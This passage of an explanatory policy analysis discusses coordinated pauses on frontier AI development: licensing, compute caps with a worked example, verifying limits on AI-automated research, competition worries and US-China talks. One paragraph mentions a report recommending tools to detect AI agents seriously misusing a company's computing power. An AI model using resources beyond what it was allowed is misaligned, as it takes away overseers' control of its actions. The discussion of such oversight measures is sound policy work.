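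Independent auditors could test the models and the regulator could make the final decision, as in Alaga and Schuett's legal version of coordinated pausing. Alaga and Schuett warn that legislation takes time, that developers may lobby for weak rules, and that a regulator may be pressured to interpret the rules leniently. A domestic developer could not lawfully opt out. The regulator could keep an unlicensed foreign company out of the market, but could not recall any weights the company had published.

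### Limits on computing power and automated research

Amodei's second step could include limits on the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs developers carry out, and the use of AI to improve AI.

Computing power is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 100 days, they would perform about

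100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 8.64 million seconds = 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

If the limit were 10^26 operations per model, the developer would reach it after about 29 days. Inspectors could compare its records with its chip count, electricity use and data from cloud companies. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could also enforce a pause by cutting off access to their computers.

The limit would restrain capability less as training methods improved. If developers halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, 10^26 operations would achieve as much after three years as 8 × 10^26 do today. A regulator would have to lower the limit regularly to hold capability steady. A developer outside the system could train a larger model immediately, unless it had trouble obtaining chips.

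AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by results instead, as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level. Verifying this would require access to models that companies use only internally, so evaluators would probably need to work inside the companies. A limit on how fast AI may improve AI would be even harder to verify, because it would require an agreed measure of research progress.

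*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends some steps that evaluators could check more directly. Developers would have to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does much of the work. They would also need tools to detect AI agents seriously misusing the company's computing power. The first requirement could slow automated research to a pace that people could follow, though neither would set a speed limit.

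A joint limit on automated research would fill the gap in Anthropic's promises of delay. It could require Anthropic to wait even in a close race with a careless competitor, as long as the limit also applied to that competitor.

### Would joint limits protect the leaders?

Ferguson worries mainly that regulation and an antitrust exemption together would protect established companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules, The Indian Express reports. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

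The concern is reasonable, because a company that helps to write a safety test can influence whether its competitors pass. Compliance costs also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $50 million licence, for example, would take 0.25 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one earning $500 million. A government could reduce both problems by writing the tests itself and applying them only to the most capable models.

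Who benefits also depends on the type of limit. Suppose A is eight months ahead of B when a limit takes effect. If neither may go beyond A's current level for a year, B catches up after eight months and A loses its lead. If both must instead halve their speed, B needs sixteen months to reach A's current level, so A's lead in time doubles. A leader that wants to keep its lead therefore has a reason to prefer a speed limit to a ceiling.

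### Agreements between states

Governments could apply the same limit to developers in several countries, which would answer the objection that domestic rules only help foreign rivals. Amodei's last step would require international inspections. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that an agreement among democracies would be too narrow, and proposes an international body with the authority to certify and, where necessary, restrict the most dangerous systems. If a country with a leading developer stayed out, governments inside the agreement would again face pressure to relax their limits.

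The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. After a summit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen around November 18. Nothing the governments had announced before that meeting limited what a developer could train or release.

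Even the incident channel will need domestic rules to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require major developers to report serious incidents, then agree which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow. In his view, China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.
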